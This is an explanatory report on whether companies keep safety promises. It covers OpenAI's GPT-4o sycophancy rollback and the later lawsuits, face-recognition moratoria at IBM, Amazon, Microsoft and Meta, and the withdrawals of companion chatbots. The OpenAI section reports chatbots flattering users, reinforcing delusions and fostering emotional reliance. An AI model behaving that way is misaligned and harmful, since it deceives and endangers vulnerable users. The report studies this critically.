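In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that the work had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. It also introduced one test covering signs of delusions, psychosis or mania in a user, and another covering emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) says that by March 2026 the company was also simulating long conversations in which a user's messages change with the model's replies. These simulations might reveal harm that isn't apparent in a single reply.

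These tests are probably more important than a general score for flattery, because they cover the most serious harms. But they do not replace one, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan without making anyone dependent on it. The safety sections of four later system cards, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to an update of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, include no sycophancy score.

OpenAI probably still measures sycophancy. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead who listed sycophancy among the things a May 2026 update improved. The entry for that update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions style and quality but not sycophancy. Without a published measurement, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

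In summer 2025, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic tested each other's public models for sycophancy and other faults. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none seemed seriously misaligned, though GPT-4o was among those more willing to help with misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the tests did not include the newer GPT-5. The results therefore cannot confirm that OpenAI's new training worked.

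### Would OpenAI now block a launch?

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. A launch that never happens usually leaves no public record, so it is hard to know whether the company has done this. Its later releases give some indirect evidence:

- GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), though better than the version from August.
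- GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm. Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) put its share of acceptable responses at 88.4%, down from 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, which became the default for many paying users in August 2026, had a statistically significant decline in simulated conversations about self-harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

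OpenAI released all three. For the last two, it explained that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and that it would keep monitoring.

This looks a little like April 2025, when good results from a live trial also outweighed a warning. But the later trials were better, because OpenAI searched them for harmful responses instead of relying on users' ratings. The tests that gave the warnings are also difficult by design, so a lower score does not mean that ordinary users get worse answers. But OpenAI had cautioned in the GPT-5.1 document that harmful responses are very rare and the trials fairly small. The margins of error are therefore wide enough that a trial could easily miss a real increase in harmful responses.

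By September 2026 OpenAI had alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking abilities and an earlier security incident, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI learned from the sycophancy episode to block launches.

OpenAI's monitoring after release may have improved sooner. In June 2025 the company withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week because automated tools had flagged more content. By OpenAI's account, the withdrawal was unprompted. OpenAI announced it in one sentence and did not explain what the tools had flagged.

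### What OpenAI now tells users

OpenAI's announcements have become more informative, but not consistently. In August 2024, it described a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. Its notes now usually describe changes in tone, and some list faults. When it upgraded ChatGPT's voice in June 2025, it warned of odd sounds and changes in pitch. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports that the model still sounded stilted in Korean and Japanese.

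However, the release notes for updates to three default models between February and May 2026 list only improvements. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking and accidentally lowered a setting meant for harder problems. The release notes have no entry for that day, but OpenAI explained the change in them on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec several times. A September 2025 revision drew on public comments, and an October revision added guidance on responding to delusions without reinforcing them and on discouraging emotional reliance. These revisions make the company's intentions clearer, and critics can compare them with what the models do.

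### What the rollback restored

A rollback removes only the faults that the latest update introduced. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 had also gone through a release process with no test for sycophancy.

Repeated A/B tests could make such a fault grow. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If several of them each made the model slightly more agreeable, users might have preferred each new version to the last, and every one of those updates would have passed its A/B test. Undoing the final update would leave the effects of the earlier ones in place. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened, but the restored model clearly had problems. The *Post Mortem* commentary pointed to press accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions and noted that the pattern predated the April update.

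OpenAI's own score supports this. In the GPT-5 system card, the GPT-4o in use months after the rollback scored 0.145, nearly three times GPT-5's score. OpenAI may have changed the model slightly in the meantime, so the figure may not exactly describe the version it restored. OpenAI had also adjusted the instructions for the version that stayed in use, but acknowledged in the system card that such instructions have less effect than further training.

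The rollback was still the right first step, because OpenAI could do it within a day and knew how the older version behaved. It contained the problem, and the fix came more than three months later with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to flatter less.

### Users ask for GPT-4o back

9to5Mac reports that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI said the change would simplify ChatGPT by combining its models into one system. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users objected strongly, some because they had grown attached to the old model's agreeable manner. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

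OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

OpenAI brought the model back because customers demanded it, not because scrutiny had faded. Concern about sycophancy was growing at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published a week before GPT-5 came out, compared OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions, and the first lawsuit described below followed later in August.

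OpenAI also knew about the fault when it brought GPT-4o back, because on the day it replaced the model it had published a score showing that GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than its successor. When it later explained the return, it did not mention any repair.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for bringing GPT-4o back. Subscribers had built work around it, most of them presumably came to no harm, and losing it overnight could distress people who relied on it. But popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe when its fault is telling people what they want to hear, and the users who most wanted GPT-4o back may have included those it affected most.

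The bowel drug alosetron also returned because patients campaigned for it, but the FDA restricted it to those with the most to gain. OpenAI instead limited GPT-4o to paying users, who are not necessarily at lower risk.

OpenAI added a more relevant safeguard within two months. In October it began moving conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o or another non-reasoning model. GPT-4o stayed available for ordinary use, and the change addressed some of the greatest risk, provided that the system recognised the distress.

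### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. In July 2026, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported that the case was taking chatbot sycophancy to a jury.

Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press report.

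These allegations concern the original release of GPT-4o, about a year before the flattering update. If they are true, the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was dangerous too. OpenAI's admission that it overruled testers does not prove them, because it concerns only the later update. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the chatbot contributed to each person's harm.

Lawsuits keep attention on a product, but they may also make a company less open. OpenAI published its sycophancy scores and its account of the rollback before the Raine suit, and the four later system cards without a score all came after it. A lawyer would have good reason to advise against publishing how often a model flatters people. The timing may still be a coincidence, since OpenAI was also moving to tests of more serious harms.

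The litigation has continued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October.

### Retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could also still build products on it at the time of the February removal.

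OpenAI explained the removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be half a million of the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April 2025. It also wrote that newer models now offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for. It did not cite sycophancy or the lawsuits, so the removal is little evidence that OpenAI had learned a safety lesson.

OpenAI said the complaints that brought GPT-4o back also directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" or adjust how warm ChatGPT sounds. A warm model can still avoid flattery and tell users when they are wrong. But GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, did slightly worse on emotional reliance. The difference was uncertain, and OpenAI did not attribute it to the warmer style.

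OpenAI seems to have learned from the protests how to withdraw a model. When it introduced a new default in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported. Later that month it gave users 90 days' notice before removing o3 and 30 days' before removing GPT-4.5. Subscribers can easily check whether OpenAI keeps to those dates, but not whether it keeps most of its promises about sycophancy.

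## Face recognition moratoria since 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each made a promise about face recognition within four days in June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The protests that followed drew attention to how police use technology to track people, and critics had already objected that face recognition misidentified people with darker skin. The three promises are more than six years old, which makes them a better test of whether companies keep their word after attention has faded than OpenAI's promises about sycophancy, which are less than two years old.

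### What each company promised

IBM was the first company to withdraw, and it went the furthest. In a letter to five members of Congress on 8 June, IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". The withdrawal applied to every customer, and IBM set no end date or condition for a return. IBM also opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. But because it had ruled out only "general purpose" software, IBM could still build face recognition for a particular client, and ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that the company would keep supporting existing clients.

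On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology", quoted in Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The technology is part of Rekognition, a cloud service that analyses images and video. Amazon exempted organisations such as Thorn, which use it to help rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. The company hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", according to DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020), but it did not promise to wait for those rules. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that the company did not say why it was acting then.

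A day later, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police departments until "there is a strong national law grounded in human rights", according to a statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that no US police department was buying it at the time, according to Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). The promise therefore ruled out future sales without ending any existing ones.

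| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General-purpose face recognition and analysis software | Face recognition technology | Face recognition technology |
| Customers | All | Police | US police departments |
| Duration | No limit | One year | Until the condition is met |
| Condition for return | None | None | A strong national law grounded in human rights |
| What the wording left open | Custom software, existing clients | Groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims | Federal agencies, police abroad |

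Anyone could check Amazon's date. Microsoft's condition is harder to check, because Microsoft would decide for itself whether a law was strong enough.

### How Amazon narrowed its promise

Amazon changed the scope of its moratorium within about two weeks. Computer Weekly compared archived copies of the company's terms of service. The copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and the copies from 26 June onwards limited it to criminal investigations.

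Amazon still has a moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology, but it is narrower than the one announced in June 2020, which covered all police use. Under the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, last updated on 11 May 2026, the moratorium applies to police departments' use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature" for criminal investigations. Police may still use Rekognition to find faces in a picture or describe their features, and may use it for work other than criminal investigation. The 2020 announcement's exception for finding missing people named outside organisations, but the current terms let anyone, including the police, use face comparison for that purpose.

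A neighbouring clause is harder to reconcile with the moratorium, because in it AWS sets rules for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must publicly disclose that it uses face recognition. Except in emergencies, it also needs an independent review, such as a court order, before it can keep a particular person under sustained surveillance. AWS defines a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main job is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. Most people would call that a police department, a term the moratorium clause does not define.

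The two clauses are consistent only if some law enforcement agencies are not police departments, or if Amazon is keeping the rules ready for when the moratorium ends. Under the first reading, those agencies would most likely be federal ones, such as the FBI.

In May 2021, shortly before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely, as ACLU of Washington (2021) reported. A spokesperson would not give further detail, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. The ban was still in Amazon's terms five years after the original promise would have expired. But since the extension it has had no end date or condition, so Amazon could end it at any time without breaking its word.

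### The FBI and the British police

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found an FBI project called Tyr in a Justice Department list of AI uses. The FBI planned to customise Amazon's Rekognition to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The campaign group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium.

Amazon told Computer Weekly that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". It pointed out that Rekognition has many functions that do not compare faces, and that nothing in the Justice Department's list indicated a violation. This is a fair answer to the accusation, because the entry did not explicitly mention face recognition and searching for weapons does not require it. Computer Weekly had also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face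 functions, and whether local police could reach them through the FBI. Amazon answered none of these questions, and the FBI declined to comment.

Amazon relaxed the promise it announced on 10 June 2020 when it issued its terms on 26 June, and it has not relaxed those terms since. Few people would have compared the announcement with the terms until a dispute arose.

Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports a more direct accusation by a former employee, Charles Forrest, who claims in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition services to British police. Amazon replied that it does not let police use the face comparison feature. The article describes the moratorium as worldwide, which makes it less likely that AWS wrote its rules for law enforcement agencies with foreign police in mind. Amazon's terms allow police to buy the rest of Rekognition,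 so Forrest's claim would establish a breach only if they had bought face comparison for criminal investigations.

### IBM and Microsoft after 2020

In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to develop a biometrics platform for the British government that would include face recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM replied with its earlier wording, that it still did not offer general-purpose face recognition, and said the platform was not for mass surveillance. The system matches photographs of suspects against a database and cannot process video of a crowd.

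That reply is consistent with IBM's 2020 letter, in which the company gave up a general-purpose product and opposed certain uses. However, the letter was part of an appeal for police reform, and many readers would have concluded that IBM would no longer supply face recognition to police unless they noticed the words "general purpose".

In 2020 Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to police departments, which would still have allowed a contractor to buy the software and run it for them. Microsoft has since closed that gap in the terms for its Azure cloud services, which bar use by or on behalf of a US police department. In 2024 it added a similar ban to its terms for OpenAI's models on Azure, a product that did not exist in 2020. Extending the commitment to a new kind of technology is good evidence that someone in the company still takes it seriously. The ban on police departments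 still does not cover federal agencies.

### Whether the pauses helped or hindered legislation

When the companies announced their pauses, Democrats in Congress had already proposed a police reform package that would have restricted federal officers' use of face recognition and banned it with body cameras, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. IBM had addressed its letter to sponsors of the package. Some observers expected the pauses to help, as in The Next Web's headline *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020).

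Critics thought a voluntary pause might take the place of legislation. If the best-known sellers have stopped, legislators may feel less need to act, and the companies can start selling again once the pressure eases. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that advocacy groups called the ban a "public relations stunt".

The record in Congress does not strongly support either view. The House passed the reform package in 2020 and again in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate, mainly over other provisions, such as officers' protection from lawsuits. Congress did not pass a national law on police face recognition in the year Amazon gave it, and still has not, but there is little reason to think it would have done so if Amazon had kept selling. The pauses did not stop legislation everywhere, since states and cities passed bans and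 restrictions during that year, as Biometric Update reported when Amazon extended the moratorium.

Amazon's extension may have mattered more than the original pause, because it removed a June 2021 return date that would have put pressure on legislators and given campaigners something to publicize. Still, the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted much stronger limits, welcomed the extension because it thought police use of the product was as dangerous as it had been a year earlier.

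Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police* quotes Smith's warning that responsible companies might cede the market to "those that are not prepared to take a stand", which both sides could accept as an argument for a law. Other vendors did go on selling face recognition to police. The pauses changed where police could buy the technology, but probably had much less effect on how much they used it.

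### Meta deletes a billion templates

Meta had used face recognition on a far larger scale, to suggest whom to tag in Facebook photographs. The system stored a template of each person's face, a set of numbers that software can compare with a new picture. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people.

Meta kept the face recognition software it had developed, and users' photographs stayed on Facebook. The company did not promise to give up the technology, and wrote that face recognition could still help people prove their identity and prevent fraud.

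Meta settled a class action over the tagging feature for $650 million in 2021 and a lawsuit by the state of Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*. Texas had alleged that Meta collected and stored residents' biometric data without their consent.

Meta brought back face recognition in October 2024, about three months after the Texas settlement. It began testing the technology to detect scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to let people locked out of their accounts prove their identity with a video selfie. It said it would delete the face data after each comparison. Reuters reported at the time that the advertisement trial would exclude Britain, the European Union, South Korea, Texas and Illinois because Meta lacked regulatory clearance there.

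This return did not break the 2021 promise, and it addressed some of the earlier objections. People had objected to a permanent collection of face templates that Meta had built without proper consent. The new checks serve a narrower purpose and do not require Meta to keep templates of a billion people. Outsiders still have to take Meta's word that it deletes the data.

Deleting face templates is harder to reverse than switching a feature off. Microsoft could restore Recall with an update, and xAI could lift its limits on Grok within minutes, but a company that has deleted its templates has to compute them again. This would be fairly easy for Meta technically, because it still has the photographs and the software. It would be harder legally, because in places with biometric privacy laws Meta would first need people's permission. Deletion is therefore a strong commitment mainly where the law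 makes it hard to collect the data again. It also protects people in the meantime by preventing the templates from being stolen or misused.

### A memo about when to launch

Engineers tried to include face recognition in Meta's first camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, but Meta dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update.

On 13 February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was working on face recognition again, under the internal name Name Tag. The newspaper had seen a document from Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes its smart glasses. Straight Arrow News' *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses* dates the document to May 2025. As quoted by FlowingData (2026), Reality Labs planned to launch "during a dynamic political environment", when "many civil society groups that we would expect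 to attack us" had "their resources focused on other concerns".

Companies seldom write down such reasoning, or at least outsiders seldom see it. In the other cases, outsiders can only guess at the motive by comparing when a product returned with the amount of press coverage. Here, people at the company treated their critics' lack of capacity as a reason to launch. The memo also suggests that Reality Labs did not think it had answered the objections, because it still expected the attacks.

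The memo is limited evidence because it came from one division, only parts of it are public, and Meta did not launch the feature in the year after it was written. Companies also choose launch dates with publicity in mind. The memo included a plan to introduce Name Tag at a conference for the blind before offering it to everyone. Blind people could benefit greatly from knowing who is in front of them, but a launch there would also have brought Meta more sympathetic coverage.

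In its replies, Meta did not dispute the memo or explain the passage about timing. It said it was still "thinking through" the feature. In April 2026 more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta abandon the feature because stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers. The size of that coalition suggests that Reality Labs had overestimated how distracted its critics would be. In a reply reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said that its competitors offered such a product and it did not, and that "we would take a very thoughtful approach before rolling anything out".

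Meta's app already contained much of the system. In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the company had added the code over several updates that year. The app was on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reported that the code included three AI models, which detected faces, cropped them and turned them into biometric signatures. The code could also store the faces of people it failed to recognise. Meta had not switched the feature on, and Campbell's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) described it as unreleased.

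Before WIRED published, Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, declined to explain how the system worked, saying "the feature does not exist". The next day Meta removed nearly all the code. Stone then called the feature "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision. Meta did not explain the removal or say whether it had planned it beforehand.

Removing the code was not a pullback in the sense used here, because Meta had neither released nor announced Name Tag. It was a quick response to scrutiny, but it came with no promise. A month later Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses of face recognition in its glasses, including help for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). In August *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify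 People* (Cox, 2026) described a newly published Meta patent for a system that would recognise the people at an event and assemble a highlight reel of the evening. Neither development suggests that Meta has given up the idea, although companies patent many things they never sell.

PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that Meta engineers discussed one version that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another with a wider reach. The narrower version would pose less danger to strangers, but it would not settle the question of consent, because accepting someone as a contact is different from agreeing to let their glasses identify you. The question of consent also ended the tagging feature in Muse Image.

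### Why some promises lasted

Microsoft and Amazon gave up little identifiable revenue. Microsoft had no US police customers, and Amazon could keep selling police every Rekognition function except face comparison. Meta, by contrast, sells smart glasses to the public, wants people to use its AI assistant through them, and has pointed out that competitors already offer face recognition. As the feature becomes more valuable, Meta has more to lose by leaving it out of the glasses.

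Narrow wording also helped the moratoria last. Amazon has been able to defend its promise for six years partly because the June 2020 terms prohibit so little. Under the broader announcement, it would have had to refuse more business or openly break its word. Because narrow wording can make a promise last longer but achieve less, the number of years a company has kept one is a poor measure of how much it protected people.

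Legal costs seem to have influenced Meta more than its own statements did. It shut down the tagging feature in the year of the $650 million settlement, and later kept its scam-check test out of Texas and Illinois, where privacy laws had proved expensive. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms*, which apply to Rekognition customers, also name the Illinois law. Companies must keep obeying such a law after the press loses interest, because people can still sue.

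Partly for that reason, campaigners responded to Name Tag by asking for legislation instead of another promise. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House unanimously passed a privacy bill that would let people sue companies that violate it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told WIRED that removing the code did not undo Meta's decision to ship it.

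## Companion chatbots withdrawn from the public or from teenagers

Character.AI and Meta have shut teenagers out of their companion chatbots but still offer them to adults, much as Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to one kind of customer but kept selling it to others. Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in long private conversations. These restrictions are recent, so this section starts with an older case from South Korea, where a developer withdrew its chatbot from everyone in 2021 and relaunched it in 2022.

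### Lee Luda: a chatbot built from private messages

Lee Luda, also known as Iruda, had the persona of a 20-year-old college student. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release. In early January 2021, users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

Luda also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times*. These came from real conversations. Scatter Lab, the startup that made Luda, also ran apps that gave dating advice to people who submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, a messaging service. According to *Verdict*, the company had trained Luda on 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without their permission.

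Scatter Lab suspended Luda that month. Officials from the privacy regulator and the internet security agency inspected its office, and some of the dating app's users prepared a class action, according to Asia Economy. The company promised to discard Luda's database and its trained model. But Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* also reports the company's claims that the database contained no identifying information and that the model could not leak personal information. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the bank account numbers, so at this stage Scatter Lab either did not understand its failure or did not want to admit it.

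Scatter Lab's promise to discard the database also did not cover the original messages. Users had demanded that the company destroy them, but it offered to exclude the data of people who objected. As Meta did with its face templates, Scatter Lab would delete the data it had computed and keep most of the messages used to compute it.

In April 2021, about 100 days after the investigation began, the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won ($92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, this was the first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides the total into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. The total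 was about 15 cents per person whose messages the company had used. The violations concerned personal data, so the regulator left Scatter Lab to deal with the chatbot's abusive remarks.

### What Scatter Lab rebuilt

The first Luda picked its replies from a store of messages that real people had sent. Private details got out because any name or address that Scatter Lab's filtering missed could reappear word for word. For the second version, the company removed identifying details from the training data and had the model generate its own replies. It tested the new Luda with a limited number of users before the relaunch in 2022.

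The new method removed the most direct way for data to leak. But a model that writes its own sentences can still repeat passages it has memorised, so cleaning the training data also mattered. Neither change does much to prevent abusive remarks, because a model can compose an insult that appears nowhere in its data. The trial was more relevant to that problem, since testers could provoke the chatbot before the public did.

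Luda's return was close to a repaired return, because the changes addressed a known cause. The relaunch did not cause another scandal on the scale of the one in January 2021, but this is only weak evidence that the repair worked, since fewer people may have been trying to provoke the second version.

The legal consequences of Luda's first version lasted much longer than the pullback. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ruled on the users' class action on 12 June 2025, more than four years after the suspension, and the case then went to appeal. Scatter Lab had brought Luda back long before the ruling.

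### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chats by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and the company would lower the limit until the ban took full effect.

Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the company's voluntary decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. Megan Garcia filed the best-known suit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*.

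Character.AI said it wanted to offer a "safer, creative experience", according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. It also cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked. Ending these chats for teenagers was a more serious answer to the lawsuits than a better filter would have been, because a filter can block sexual or violent replies, but someone can become dependent on a chatbot even if all its messages are harmless.

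The gradual limit gave teenagers who were attached to a character almost four weeks to get used to losing it, which was kinder than an overnight cut-off. But it also meant the company kept offering teenagers a function it had decided they should not have.

In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle the lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including Garcia's. Dawn reported that the parties did not disclose the terms and that the settlements still needed court approval. The families may have got what they wanted, but outsiders lost a chance to learn what Character.AI had known. A trial could have made internal documents and testimony public, much as recall law required Waymo to disclose the cause of its school bus violations.

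Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s has been in force since 25 November 2025, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The company set no date or condition for ending the ban and is not known to have restored the chats for under-18s. The ban's first year is too short to show whether it will last, especially as the company still runs the chats for adults and could readmit teenagers by changing its policy.

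### Meta pauses its AI characters for teenagers

Meta offered AI characters across its apps, separate from its general assistant, Meta AI. In October 2025, after criticism that its chatbots had flirted with minors, it previewed controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with the characters. It had not yet released those controls when it announced on 23 January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide "until the updated experience is ready", according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026).

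A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta was developing new characters for adults and teenagers, and was pausing the old ones "rather than building the parental controls twice". This explains why Meta would not add controls to characters it was about to replace, but not why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime when adults could keep using the same characters.

Outside pressure is a more likely reason. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were investigating Meta and other companies, and that New Mexico's lawsuit over child safety was due for trial in early February. Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about its chatbots. The trial later ended in a $375 million verdict against the company. Meta had good reason to cut off teenagers' access to the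 characters, though the timing does not prove that it acted because of the trial.

The pause protects more teenagers than the parental controls would have, because it applies to every user Meta recognises as a teenager, while a control works only if a parent knows about it and uses it. If the characters return with parental controls, as Meta has promised, many teenagers will have less protection than during the pause, though perhaps more than before it.

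Meta also said the new characters would give age-appropriate answers and keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). Outsiders could easily test this promise by opening a teenager's account and asking a character to flirt. The condition for bringing the characters back is much vaguer, because Meta decides when the new version is "ready".

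### What Meta's new tools cover

Meta has released several safety tools for teenagers since the pause, but those it announced in July and October 2026 are for conversations with the Meta AI assistant. Neither announcement covers the AI characters or reports their return, so these tools don't show that Meta has met its condition.

The July tool alerts parents when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that an AI system flags these conversations and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Meta said it would "err on the side of caution" when a teenager's intent was unclear. It was also building a way to contact emergency services if someone appeared to be in immediate danger. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that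 the alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, with other countries to follow by the end of the year.

In October Meta extended another tool, which it had introduced in five countries in April. Parents can see the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). They can open broad topics such as school, travel and health to see narrower ones such as mental health, according to a Japanese report on the worldwide release (CoRRiENTE, 2026, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*). A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer. Parents can also choose a "Limited Content" setting that restricts the conversations further.

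These tools could help some families greatly, and keeping the conversations private may make teenagers more willing to ask for help. But parents would learn little about the harm Garcia alleged from a list of topics. If a teenager confided in a chatbot for hours each night, the conversations might be listed under "entertainment" or "lifestyle", and the parent would not see how attached the teenager had become. If Meta applied the same tool to the new characters, the tool would need to show parents at least how much time their teenager spent with each one.

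### What the August agreement covers

On 26 August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with more than 50 attorneys general of US states and territories, and a judge approved it the next day. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, nearly a third of which depends on what TikTok and YouTube do. Most of the terms bind the company for ten years.

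The terms Meta lists concern Instagram and Facebook, and include a two-hour daily limit, a block between midnight and 6am, and fewer notifications during school hours. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) likewise describes changes to those two platforms. None of the terms Meta lists covers AI characters, so it could bring them back for teenagers without breaking any of those terms.

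Officials seem to regard chatbots as a separate problem. The Illinois Attorney General had already co-led a coalition in 2025 that called on AI companies to prevent sexually inappropriate conversations with children. Whitford and Miller (2026) report in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Colorado's attorney general said on the day of the agreement that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern".

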